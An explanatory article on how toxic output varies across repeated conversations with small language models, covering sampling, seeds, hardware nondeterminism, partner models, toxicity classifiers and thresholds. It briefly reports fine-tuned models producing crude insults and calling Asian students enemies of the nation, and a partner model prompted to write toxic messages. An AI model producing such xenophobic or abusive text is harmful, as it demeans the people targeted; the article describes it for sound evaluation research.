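# How Much Toxic Output Varies Between Repeated Conversations with the Same Small Language Model

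## Why the same model gives different conversations

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Most models choose among the likely words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same message in different ways, and two conversations that begin identically can end very differently. A single conversation used to test a model for toxic language (roughly, rude or abusive text) may therefore not be typical of that model. Testers can check by repeating the conversation many times, which takes little computing power with small language models because they run on one graphics card.

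### Sampling, temperature and seed

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" to show how a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each word that could follow: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", 0.08 to "that". The software draws a random number and picks a word in line with those probabilities, which is what "sampling" means here. It then adds the word to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model to get probabilities for the next one. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter for what follows.)

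Two runs that reach this point would produce the same word only about one time in three. Most words in a sentence are more predictable than that, but a reply contains many words. If two runs had a 95 per cent chance of producing the same word at each step, they would produce the same hundred-word reply only 0.6 per cent of the time.

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to almost 0.6 and "that" falls to about 0.02; at 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95. At 0, the software always picks the most likely word. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of rare words proportionally the most. A word with one chance in a thousand at temperature 1 has only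 a few chances in a million at 0.5, so an odd turn in the conversation that depends on such a word becomes much rarer. However, lowering the temperature does not prevent toxic output when the toxic word is the most likely one.

A generator computes the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same model, text, settings and seed, the draws should be the same, so an evaluator changes the seed to get a new run and records each seed to be able to repeat that run. SGLang, a program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes sampled text repeatable even above temperature 0.

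Without such a mode, using the same seed does not guarantee the same reply. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that this varying load is the main reason identical requests get different answers. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) compared replies across five seeds at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4 per cent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6 per cent.

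### How a conversation carries a difference forward

A model's context is the text it works from. In a chat, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see) and every earlier message from both sides. When the model generates its third reply, its first two replies are part of the input, just like the other side's messages.

An early difference between two runs can grow because the probabilities of each word depend on the conversation so far. Suppose someone complains about a colleague. In one run the model's first reply offers sympathy, and in another it offers to rewrite the angry email the person is about to send. The two contexts now differ, so the probabilities of every later word differ too. The difference doesn't always grow, since many differently worded replies lead to similar conversations, but no step in the process returns a conversation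 to its usual course.

How much two runs can differ also depends on the tested model's partner, which can be a person, a fixed script or another language model. A script sends the same messages regardless of the replies. A language model chooses its words partly at random and responds to what the tested model says, so a difference in either model's messages contributes to differences in the other's.

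A prompt does not change the trained numbers inside the model, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, whatever a model picks up from its context is gone when the conversation ends. If the evaluator starts each run with an empty context, fifty runs are therefore fifty separate draws from one process, as the statistics of repeated runs require.

### Small language models

Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but they disagree about how large a "small" model can be. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, as well as definitions that require only that the model run acceptably fast on consumer hardware. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites a limit as high as 30 billion, while *Less Is More* (2026), about a phone app, puts it at 3 billion. For repeated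 conversations, a sensible limit is roughly 12 billion parameters and a single graphics card, which includes the 7-to-12-billion-parameter models that Larsen and other evaluators have tested.

The developer in *Less Is More* wanted a small model that could run on a phone and write short hints for a word game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hobbyists and small firms can run such a model on a desktop graphics card or adapt it to their own data. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) adds that the model works offline, its owner controls which version runs, and the text need not go to another company. Control over the version also matters to evaluators, because nobody can replace the model halfway through an experiment.

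Small models are cheap to run. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fifty conversations with twelve replies each come to 600 replies, which would take half an hour on a graphics card that needed three seconds per reply.

### What evaluators mean by toxicity

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, wrote the usual definition of toxicity for Perspective API, a free service that scores text. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also gives separate scores for narrower attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks.

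Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and count 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. They also criticize it severely. The service defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and drives people away, but the people who labelled its training examples could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away, since several studies of social media have found that hostile posts keep users engaged. Researchers often use toxicity scores to measure hate speech, a narrower category that covers attacks on people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

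Evaluators score each reply from 0 to 1 with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. They count a reply as toxic if its score passes a stated threshold, usually 0.5. The result therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the reply's wording.

Toxicity is also different from compliance with a harmful request, since polite instructions for a fraud would comply without being toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from two small models after fine-tuning (extra training on new data). When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the model based on Llama produced a harmless remark about the economy (toxicity score 0.040), and the model based on Mistral produced a list of crude insults (0.899). The benchmark's automatic judge marked both as having fulfilled the request.

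A model can refuse a request in one run and comply in another, yet both replies can score as toxic. When asked to write something mean about Asian students, the Llama-based model rebuked the user and refused in one run. In another run, with the same prompt and settings, it called the students enemies of the nation. The refusal scored 0.548 and the xenophobic reply 0.654, so both count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. Much of the research on repeated runs, including Larsen's, counts refusals. These counts are evidence that a small model's behaviour varies from run to run, but they don't measure how often its replies are toxic.

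### One toxic conversation in fifty

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator runs the same scenario fifty times, each with a different random seed. The scenario specifies the system prompts, the opening message, the conversation partner and the number of rounds. The tested model is instructed to be helpful, and its partner, another language model, is instructed to be hostile. Each conversation has twelve rounds, and in each round the partner sends one message and the tested model replies once. Forty-nine conversations contain no toxic replies, while in the remaining one, eight of the twelve replies are toxic.

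That conversation is flagged because it has at least one toxic reply, and extreme because more than half of its replies are toxic. Such a case is plausible. *The Toxicity Echo Effect* (Takács) reports one flagged conversation in fifty for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with seven toxic replies.

All fifty runs used the same model and the same starting conditions. They differed only in their random draws and any rounding differences from the hardware. Chance therefore affected the outcome under any explanation, and the disagreement is over how it did so.

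The model may have a weakness, meaning that something in its training makes toxic replies likely under certain conditions. If the scenario as a whole triggered it, many of the fifty runs would have turned toxic, so the forty-nine clean runs are evidence against a weakness that broad. The weakness could still be narrower, tied to a particular request or phrase that came up in only one run. An evaluator can test for this by giving the model the same preceding text and checking whether it produces toxic replies again. Running the scenario another fifty times is a poor test, because an event that happens in one conversation out of fifty has a 36 per cent chance of not occurring at all.

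Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation for the extreme conversation. Eight toxic replies in 600 is a rate of 1.3 per cent. If every reply carried that same risk, whatever came before it, the evaluator should expect about seven of the fifty conversations to contain a toxic reply, and nearly all of those to contain only one. The chance that any of the fifty would contain eight or more is about one in forty billion.

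Simple luck of this kind is therefore a very poor explanation here. Its failure is less clear in conversations of only three rounds, where two toxic replies are enough to make a conversation extreme. At the same 1.3 per cent rate, at least one of fifty runs would be extreme about one time in forty.

A third possible cause is the course of the conversation. Once toxic words are in the context, they can make further toxic words more likely, and a partner that reacts to them can strengthen this effect. Often the tested model produces an echo, a toxic reply that repeats or quotes the partner's toxic words without being hostile, for instance while suggesting a calmer way to put them. The echo then stays in the context as a pattern the model can continue. Takács found repeated wording of this sort in nearly every flagged conversation.

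If conversational dynamics are at work, toxic replies should cluster in a particular order, with clean rounds followed by a trigger and then one toxic reply after another. In a made-up example, a reply has a 0.2 per cent chance of being toxic while the conversation is clean, and a 90 per cent chance once a toxic reply has appeared. About one conversation in fifty would then be flagged, and a conversation whose first toxic reply came in round four would end with about eight toxic replies, as in the invented case. The overall rate would be 1.2 per cent, almost the same as before. Independent replies and replies that depend on earlier ones can therefore have nearly equal average rates of toxicity but very different patterns within individual conversations.

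All three explanations can also apply at once. For example, the tested model might quote insults back nine times in ten when asked to reword an abusive message, and the hostile partner might make that request in only one run out of fifty. In that run, chance led to the request, the weakness produced the first toxic reply, and the quoted insults in the context led to more. Rerunning the scenario from the start with new seeds would show almost nothing wrong, but rerunning it from the request would produce a toxic reply nine times in ten. The higher rate is the relevant one for someone who uses the model every day to tone down angry emails.

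## Setting up the repeated conversations

The evaluator decides before the first run what can vary between runs, so the measured spread of toxic replies depends on that choice as well as on the model.

### Choosing the partner

With a fixed script, any difference between runs comes from the tested model. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight large models with five-message scripts. Each script starts with a harmless request, such as help with code, and moves through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. The researchers counted how often a model withdrew from the conversation, but the same design would work for measuring toxicity.

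A script sends its next message regardless of what the tested model replies. In four of Guey's 384 escalating conversations, the model announced in round four that it was ending the conversation, and the script sent the next insult anyway. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) warns that even a small departure in an early reply can leave later pre-recorded messages making no sense. It therefore supplies both sides of the whole earlier conversation and scores only the last reply. This gives every run the same context, but the evaluator can't learn how conversations diverge.

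An evaluator can also make a script from the partner's side of an earlier live conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses such replays to isolate the effect of a model's own earlier replies, since the user's messages stay the same while the replies change. But the recorded messages still reflect the conversation they came from, so a complaint like "stop repeating my words" only makes sense if the model has been repeating them. When *TurnFlow* (2026) gave models user messages recorded with a different model, scores shifted considerably, some up and some down.

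A second language model can respond to what the tested model wrote. In Takács's experiment the partner was Mistral-7B, and 98.1 per cent of its messages in the hostile conversations scored as toxic. The level of hostility therefore hardly varied, but the wording did, and wording matters when most toxic replies echo the partner's messages. Because both models vary, however, a count of toxic replies can't show which one made a conversation differ from the others.

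The choice of partner model also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the tested model the same on customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in that role. An evaluator comparing several models should therefore give them all the same partner. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does this, and chose its partner by having five experts rate the realism of six candidates without knowing which was which.

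Even a carefully chosen model imitates a person imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform in style and lacking realistic frustration. A hostile system prompt removes the cooperation, but the simulated user may still be too uniform. One that is abusive in 98 per cent of its messages is more consistent than most angry people.

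Logs of real users' conversations are more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Their estimates of how often the model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Public logs from WildChat gave weaker but still useful predictions. However, the method produces only one new reply per log, which the original user cannot answer, so it cannot show a conversation turning toxic over several rounds.

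Logs also reflect who was using the service. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found 13 times as much user hostility towards some models as towards others. Most of the difference appeared in the opening messages, before the model had replied, which suggests that different models attract different users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) combines real and simulated messages by taking openings from WildChat and having a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write the user's later messages.

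A language-model partner is the best default for measuring how often conversations turn toxic, because how each side reacts to the other is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A script takes less compute and may be enough for average scores. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found significantly different scores between scripted and live conversations in only 4 of 12 comparisons. But even if the averages are similar, a script could miss the one conversation in fifty in which each model's replies make the other's more toxic.

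### Fixing the scenario

Takács ran 400 conversations with a hostile partner and, for comparison, 450 neutral ones that began with everyday topics such as morning routines. If a model is just as toxic in the neutral conversations, the partner's hostility is not the cause.

Two scenarios are easiest to compare when they differ in only one respect. Guey and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user was frustrated but never insulting. On the tasks both versions covered, models ended the conversation in 1 of 64 frustrated runs and 11 of 96 abusive ones. The researchers don't attribute this difference to the abuse, because the two sets of messages also differed in other ways, such as how repetitive they were.

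The evaluator also has to decide whether the partner is hostile from the start or becomes hostile gradually. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found that insults and threats built up over a session in real logs, so gradual escalation is more realistic. But it also makes the results harder to interpret. In Guey's experiment, no model ended the conversation in the first three rounds, and 62 of 384 did so in the fifth. By then the conversation was longer and the message was harsher, and the design cannot separate the effects of length and harshness. If the partner is equally hostile throughout, a rise in toxicity over the rounds is better evidence that the conversation's history matters.

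The system prompts are part of the scenario, so changing a sentence in one creates a new scenario. Takács told Mistral-7B that it was taking part in "an experimental language generation test" and should write toxic messages, while the tested models played helpful assistants. An online provider may add its own instructions even if the evaluator leaves the system prompt out. With a local model, the evaluator can save the exact text the model receives.

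The number of rounds limits what the test can detect. In Takács's data, the first toxic reply came, on average, between rounds three and six, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's only flagged conversation turned toxic in round six, so a five-round test would have missed it. However, twelve rounds of 150-word messages come to roughly 5,000 tokens, and some programs have a lower default limit, beyond which they drop the oldest messages. The evaluator should raise this limit or at least record it.

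Recording how many rounds each conversation completed also helps, since a short one can count as extreme with fewer toxic replies. Takács reports 4,050 replies from the 400 hostile conversations, or about ten each, so some apparently stopped before round twelve.

### More repetitions or more scenarios

With computing time for fifty conversations, an evaluator could run one scenario fifty times or fifty scenarios once each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the mathematics for tests made up of questions, and it carries over to scenarios. Suppose each conversation scores 1 if it is flagged and 0 if not. The results then vary for two reasons: some scenarios are more likely than others to produce a flagged conversation, and runs of the same scenario differ by chance. Let V be the variance (a measure of spread) between scenarios and S the average variance between runs of one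 scenario. With n scenarios and K runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

(V + S/K) / n.

Extra runs of each scenario shrink only the S term, while extra scenarios shrink both terms. In Miller's example, the chance of scoring 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and S equal to 1/6. Running fifty scenarios once each would give an average with a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 0.07. Running ten scenarios five times each would give 0.11, and running one scenario fifty times would give 0.29. For estimating average behaviour across many situations with a fixed total number of runs, adding new scenarios is always better than repeating old ones.

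Running each scenario once is a poor way to study variation between repeated conversations. If ten of fifty scenarios produce a flagged conversation when run once each, the model may turn toxic every time in those ten, or one time in five in all fifty. Only repeating the scenarios can distinguish these cases. ImpactBench runs each scenario once per model, so it covers a broad range of scenarios but can't measure this variation. Guey and colleagues ran each script three times in each language, but three runs have only about a 6 per cent chance of catching an event that occurs in one conversation in fifty.

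A reasonable compromise is to run a few contrasting scenarios fifty times each, though the number of runs needed depends on the precision the evaluator wants. Four scenarios would require 200 conversations. If a language model writes both sides, each conversation has twelve rounds, and each message takes three seconds, the full set would take four hours of computing.

### Leaving the temperature alone

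Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. Miller explains why with the example of a test made up of true/false questions that the model answers in one word.

At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so its variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if it was right 51 per cent of the time at temperature 1, and always gets it wrong if it was right 49 per cent of the time. Half the questions then score 1 and half score 0, so the variance between questions is 1/4, three times as large as at temperature 1.

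Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore leaves the variance of a single answer at 1/4 but changes its source. At temperature 1, two thirds of the variance comes from sampling, and the evaluator can average that part away by asking each question many times. At temperature 0, repeating a question gives the same answer, so the evaluator can reduce the variance only by using more questions.

Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the chance of a correct answer ranges from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have a chance of a correct answer above one half.

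In a toxicity test, this kind of distortion can hide the rare events the evaluator is looking for. Suppose the model has a 2 per cent chance of choosing an insulting word at some point in the conversation. At temperature 0 it never chooses that word, so none of fifty runs contains the insult. If the chance were 60 per cent, all fifty runs would contain it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the same is true of safety testing in general, where rare toxic outputs show up only when evaluators sample many times.

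In Larsen's tests of small models, temperature strongly affected how consistently they refused harmful prompts. At temperature 0, between 5 and 12 per cent of the prompts got different decisions across five seeds, depending on the model, partly because the judging was inconsistent. At temperature 1, roughly 13 to 24 per cent did. But raising the temperature to get more variety also causes problems. The models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, which Larsen suspects is because their text became less coherent.

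The best temperature for the test is the one at which people will use the model, and it should be reported. Takács does not report a temperature, so an evaluator who gets a different rate of flagged conversations cannot tell whether the models or the settings caused the difference. The tested model and its partner each have their own temperature, and changing them separately can help find the cause of an extreme conversation.

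### Seeds and logs

Takács ran the conversations with AgentDialogues, a free program written for that experiment. According to the documentation, Savalera's *agent-dialogues*, the evaluator describes a scenario in a text file that specifies the two models, their system prompts, the opening messages and the number of rounds. The file can also turn on a toxicity classifier that scores every message. The evaluator can write several of the partner's messages in advance, one per round, so that a conversation starts from a script before the partner model takes over.

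Adding "--batch 50" to the command runs the scenario fifty times. Each run uses a different seed and records it in its own log file. The evaluator can replay a run by starting the scenario again with the same seed. The documented scenario settings do not include temperature, so an evaluator who relies on them gets the underlying software's default and should find out what it is.

The same seed does not guarantee the same text, so the evaluator should also keep a full transcript. This makes it possible to feed the first five rounds of an extreme conversation back to the model word for word and regenerate round six with as many new seeds as needed.

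### Why runs differ at temperature 0

A model's replies can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

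The company asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The change also made generation slower, and a test with the small model Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26.

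*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which tested models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, also attributes such differences on a single graphics card to batch size. Running one conversation at a time should therefore make temperature 0 repeatable, but the measurements in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) do not fit this. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b on a single card with a batch size of 1 and divided the number of different answers to each prompt by the number of runs. The average was 0.093 at temperature 0 and 0.987 at temperature 0.7.

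Even identical answers score above 0, since one distinct answer in thirty runs counts as 0.033 and one in twenty as 0.05. The lower figure, 0.093, therefore means only two or three different texts per prompt, and Nicholson does not explain where they came from. The higher figure is puzzling because Nicholson reports using fixed seeds. If every run had used the same seed, most answers at temperature 0.7 should have matched too. Either the seeds differed between runs or the setting had no effect. The measurements cover only the wording of single replies, not whether any were toxic.

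Changing the hardware adds further variation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. With 32-bit numbers, which reduce rounding error, both fell to zero. The researchers recommend repeated sampling above temperature 0, or 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature 0.

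When an evaluator samples at a temperature of 0.7 with a new seed for each run, rounding adds little to the spread because almost every reply is already different. Rounding matters mainly when replaying a run, which is most likely to match the original on the same machine with the same software and batch size.

### A sample specification

The plan below is for one hostile scenario, with 50 runs of 12 rounds each. The model names and the temperature are examples.

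| Part of the test | Setting | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Qwen2.5-7B | Exact version and number format, including any compression |
| Partner | Mistral-7B, hostile throughout | The same details as for the tested model |
| Prompts | Identical in every run | Full text of both system prompts and the opening message, plus any text the software adds |
| Length | 12 rounds, up to 300 tokens per message | Rounds completed, reason each message ended, context limit |
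| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 for both models | Every sampling setting, including defaults |
| Seeds | A new pair for each run, one per model | Both seeds, with the run number |
| Computer | One graphics card, one conversation at a time | Card type, software versions, batch size |
| Conversation | Empty context at the start of each run | Every message in full and in order, with errors and retries |
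| Scoring | One classifier for all messages | Classifier version and every raw score |

For a model accessed through an online service, the log should also include the model name that the service returns. Guey and colleagues recorded both the name they requested and the name returned, which often included a date and so identified the version more precisely.

The evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle failed runs. The evaluator can restart a crashed run with the same seeds but should keep the failed attempt in the log. In a toxicity test, refusals should stay in the data because they are one of the ways the model can respond to abuse, and leaving them out would change the rate of toxic replies. Nicholson excluded them along with technical errors, which is defensible in a study of wording.

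## Scoring the replies

Running four scenarios fifty times each, with twelve rounds per conversation, produces 2,400 replies, so evaluators usually have a program score them. The program makes mistakes, some of which look like differences between runs. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that the company's toxicity classifier, Detoxify, gives the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a score of 99.7 per cent, which falls to 0.05 per cent without the word "stupid". If a model happened to use that word in only one of two runs, that run would seem toxic even though the model had insulted nobody.

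### Three kinds of scorer

Detoxify is free and runs on the evaluator's own computer. Unitary's documentation page for one version, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists three models. "Original" was trained on comments from Wikipedia, "unbiased" on comments from news sites, and "multilingual" on both, in seven languages. Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. All the training data came from competitions that Jigsaw ran, so Detoxify's scores reflect largely the same definition of toxicity as those of Jigsaw's own Perspective API.

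The evaluator should record which of the three models scored the replies and where the model file came from. Unitary warns that the copies on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, give different results from its own library. Takács's results include a score for sexually explicit text. The original model doesn't produce that score, so Takács presumably used one of the other two.

Perspective runs on Google's servers and covers 18 languages, but outsiders know little about the people who labelled its training data. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the official documentation doesn't mention. A 150-word reply has roughly 900 characters, so an insult in its second half may not affect the score.

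A language-model judge doesn't need to be trained on labelled comments. The evaluator writes a prompt that defines toxicity, includes the reply and asks for a label. The prompt can also include the partner's message, which gives the judge context that Detoxify and Perspective lack.

Judges vary widely in accuracy. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared seven judges' labels with human labels on posts by fans of romance video games. GPT-4o mini found 72 per cent of the toxic posts, and 79 per cent of the posts it flagged were toxic. The larger GPT-4o found only 40 per cent of the toxic posts. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters also found 40 per cent, but only 9 per cent of the posts it flagged were toxic. Perspective found 58 per cent, and 37 per cent of the posts it flagged were toxic. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a larger judge is better, or that a judge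 small enough to run on the same graphics card as the tested model is accurate enough.

### What a score of 0.5 means

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A reply in that discussion confirms that Detoxify's scores are also probabilities. A high score therefore means that readers would probably find the text toxic, not that the insult is severe. Detoxify scores the complaint about the stupid essay at 99.7 per cent and the claim that women are less smart than men at 91.4 per cent.

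Even when read as probabilities, the scores can overstate the chance that a reply is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the text is as typical of toxic comments as of harmless ones. If only one reply in a hundred is toxic, a reply with that score has about a one per cent chance of being toxic.

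Labeling replies as toxic or not at a threshold of 0.5 discards how far each score is from the threshold, so a reply scoring 0.51 counts the same as one scoring 0.99 but differently from one scoring 0.49. Of the two replies about Asian students described earlier, only the xenophobic one still counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.6, and neither does at 0.7, the starting point suggested in the GitHub reply. A conversation in which seven of twelve replies score 0.55 and the rest score near zero is extreme at a threshold of 0.5 but has no toxic replies at 0.6.

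Keeping the raw scores lets the evaluator recount the toxic replies at other thresholds, such as 0.3 and 0.7. If a conversation is extreme at every threshold, the choice of threshold isn't the reason. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the scores, but a low average can hide the few very high scores that a test for rare toxic replies is meant to find.

An evaluator who wants to measure severity has to ask for a rating of how toxic each reply is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) had language models rate the toxicity of posts and compared their ratings with people's. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.77 for an OpenAI model and 0.72 for a small Gemma model that cost about a tenth as much.

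### Quoted insults

The most serious problem in scoring replies to a hostile partner is that the model sometimes quotes the partner's insults. Takács describes a reply in which the model promised to stay calm, then listed the partner's insults and answered each one considerately. Detoxify scored such replies as toxic because, as Unitary acknowledges, insulting words usually produce a high score regardless of the author's tone or intent.

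Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who objects to being called an idiot mentions the word without using it as an insult. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well automatic scorers separate the two. They collected hateful statements and experts' replies arguing against them, which often repeated some of the hateful wording. Perspective's toxicity score marked 20 per cent of the replies as hateful and missed 37 per cent of the hateful statements. GPT-4's error rates were lower, at 9 and 20 per cent. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the language models' errors.

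Takács argues that quoted insults should count, because hostile words cause stress and a well-meaning reply that repeats them exposes the reader to them again. This argument relies on research about rudeness between people at work. The experiment had no human readers, so it couldn't measure this effect. But counting quotations also makes practical sense, because a company may not want its assistant to print slurs for any reason, and a rule that doesn't depend on intent is easy to apply consistently.

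The objection is that the toxicity rate then depends heavily on how often a model quotes. A model that refuses to engage scores near zero, while one that works through a list of insults scores high. Someone who asks for help with an angry email may also need the model to quote the phrases to change. Gligorić and colleagues worry more generally that penalizing quotation suppresses speech that challenges abuse.

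Takács's results depend heavily on this choice. Detoxify flagged 68 of 4,050 replies, or 1.7 per cent. Takács reports that all of them involved repetition and that the models remained helpful throughout. If all 68 were harmless quotations, the models were never hostile in their own words, and neither of the experiment's two extreme conversations would still count as extreme. But repetition alone does not prove that the replies were harmless, since a model can also repeat an insult to attack its partner.

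Researchers should give each reply two toxicity labels, one for the whole text and one for the model's own words, and publish both rates. The rate for whole replies measures how often a user would see toxic text. The rate for the model's own words is better evidence of whether the model became hostile, so researchers should use it to judge whether an extreme conversation points to a hostile model.

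A program can estimate the second label by removing text in quotation marks and long phrases copied from the partner, then scoring what remains. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tried something similar on replies that opposed hate speech online. Removing block quotes and replacing common slurs with "person" hardly changed the average toxicity. The study concludes that people rarely mentioned hate speech in those replies, so the result is weak evidence about models answering a partner that insults them in every message. The program also misses paraphrased insults, and it deletes a copied insult even when the model directs it at the user. A person should therefore read every reply whose label changes.

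### When scorers disagree

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scored conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links. It used Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, a free service that checks text for harmful content, including hate, harassment and self-harm.

| Share flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| All model replies | 1.6% | 3.2% |
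| All user messages | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Grok's replies | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude's replies | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Conversations with a flagged model reply | 3.0% | 5.8% |

Detoxify flagged a much larger share of users' messages than of models' replies, while OpenAI's tool flagged a slightly larger share of the replies. Of the five chatbots, Claude had the highest rate on Detoxify, though its sample was only 946 conversations, and Grok had the highest on OpenAI's tool. Yan and colleagues suspect that one tool is better suited to the way users write and the other to the way assistants write. Some of the disagreement also arises because the tools measure different things, since a reply about self-harm can be harmful without being rude. The researchers also used a Detoxify threshold of 0.1. At the usual 0.5, Detoxify would have flagged fewer messages, and the gap between the two tools on model replies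 would have been wider.

Two scorers can agree and still be wrong. *Breaking Bad Tokens* reports a correlation of 0.91 between Detoxify and Perspective scores for replies from the small model Gemma-2-2B. But both classifiers learned from data that Jigsaw collected, so they may make the same mistakes.

Language-model judges add another kind of error. Larsen had two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label about 35,000 replies from two small models as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1 per cent. However, most replies were refusals, so two judges handing out labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 71.2 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

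(0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

Claude classified 2,915 replies as full compliance and Llama classified 1,955, so the choice of judge alone could raise the measured rate by about half. For toxicity, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared its judges with human labels on 766 social media posts, and the best judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.72.

A judge can also give identical replies different labels. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model had given exactly the same reply five times at temperature 0. Claude, the judge, labeled those replies inconsistently for 1 of 643 Llama prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen prompts. It was running at its default temperature of 1, so setting the judge's temperature to 0 is part of the remedy, even when the tested model runs at a higher temperature. Larsen's labels concern refusals, but a toxicity judge that samples its answers could add similar false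 variation between runs.

Detoxify doesn't sample, so it gives the same text essentially the same score each time. If it wrongly flags a harmless phrase once, it will probably flag it again in similar sentences.

### Perspective's changes and closure

An online scorer can change between tests. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for models to complete. The published scores dated from before September 2020. Rescoring the same texts in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic prompts from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a drop of 49 per cent, but the two counts give 46 per cent.

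The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models from least to most toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same replies, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

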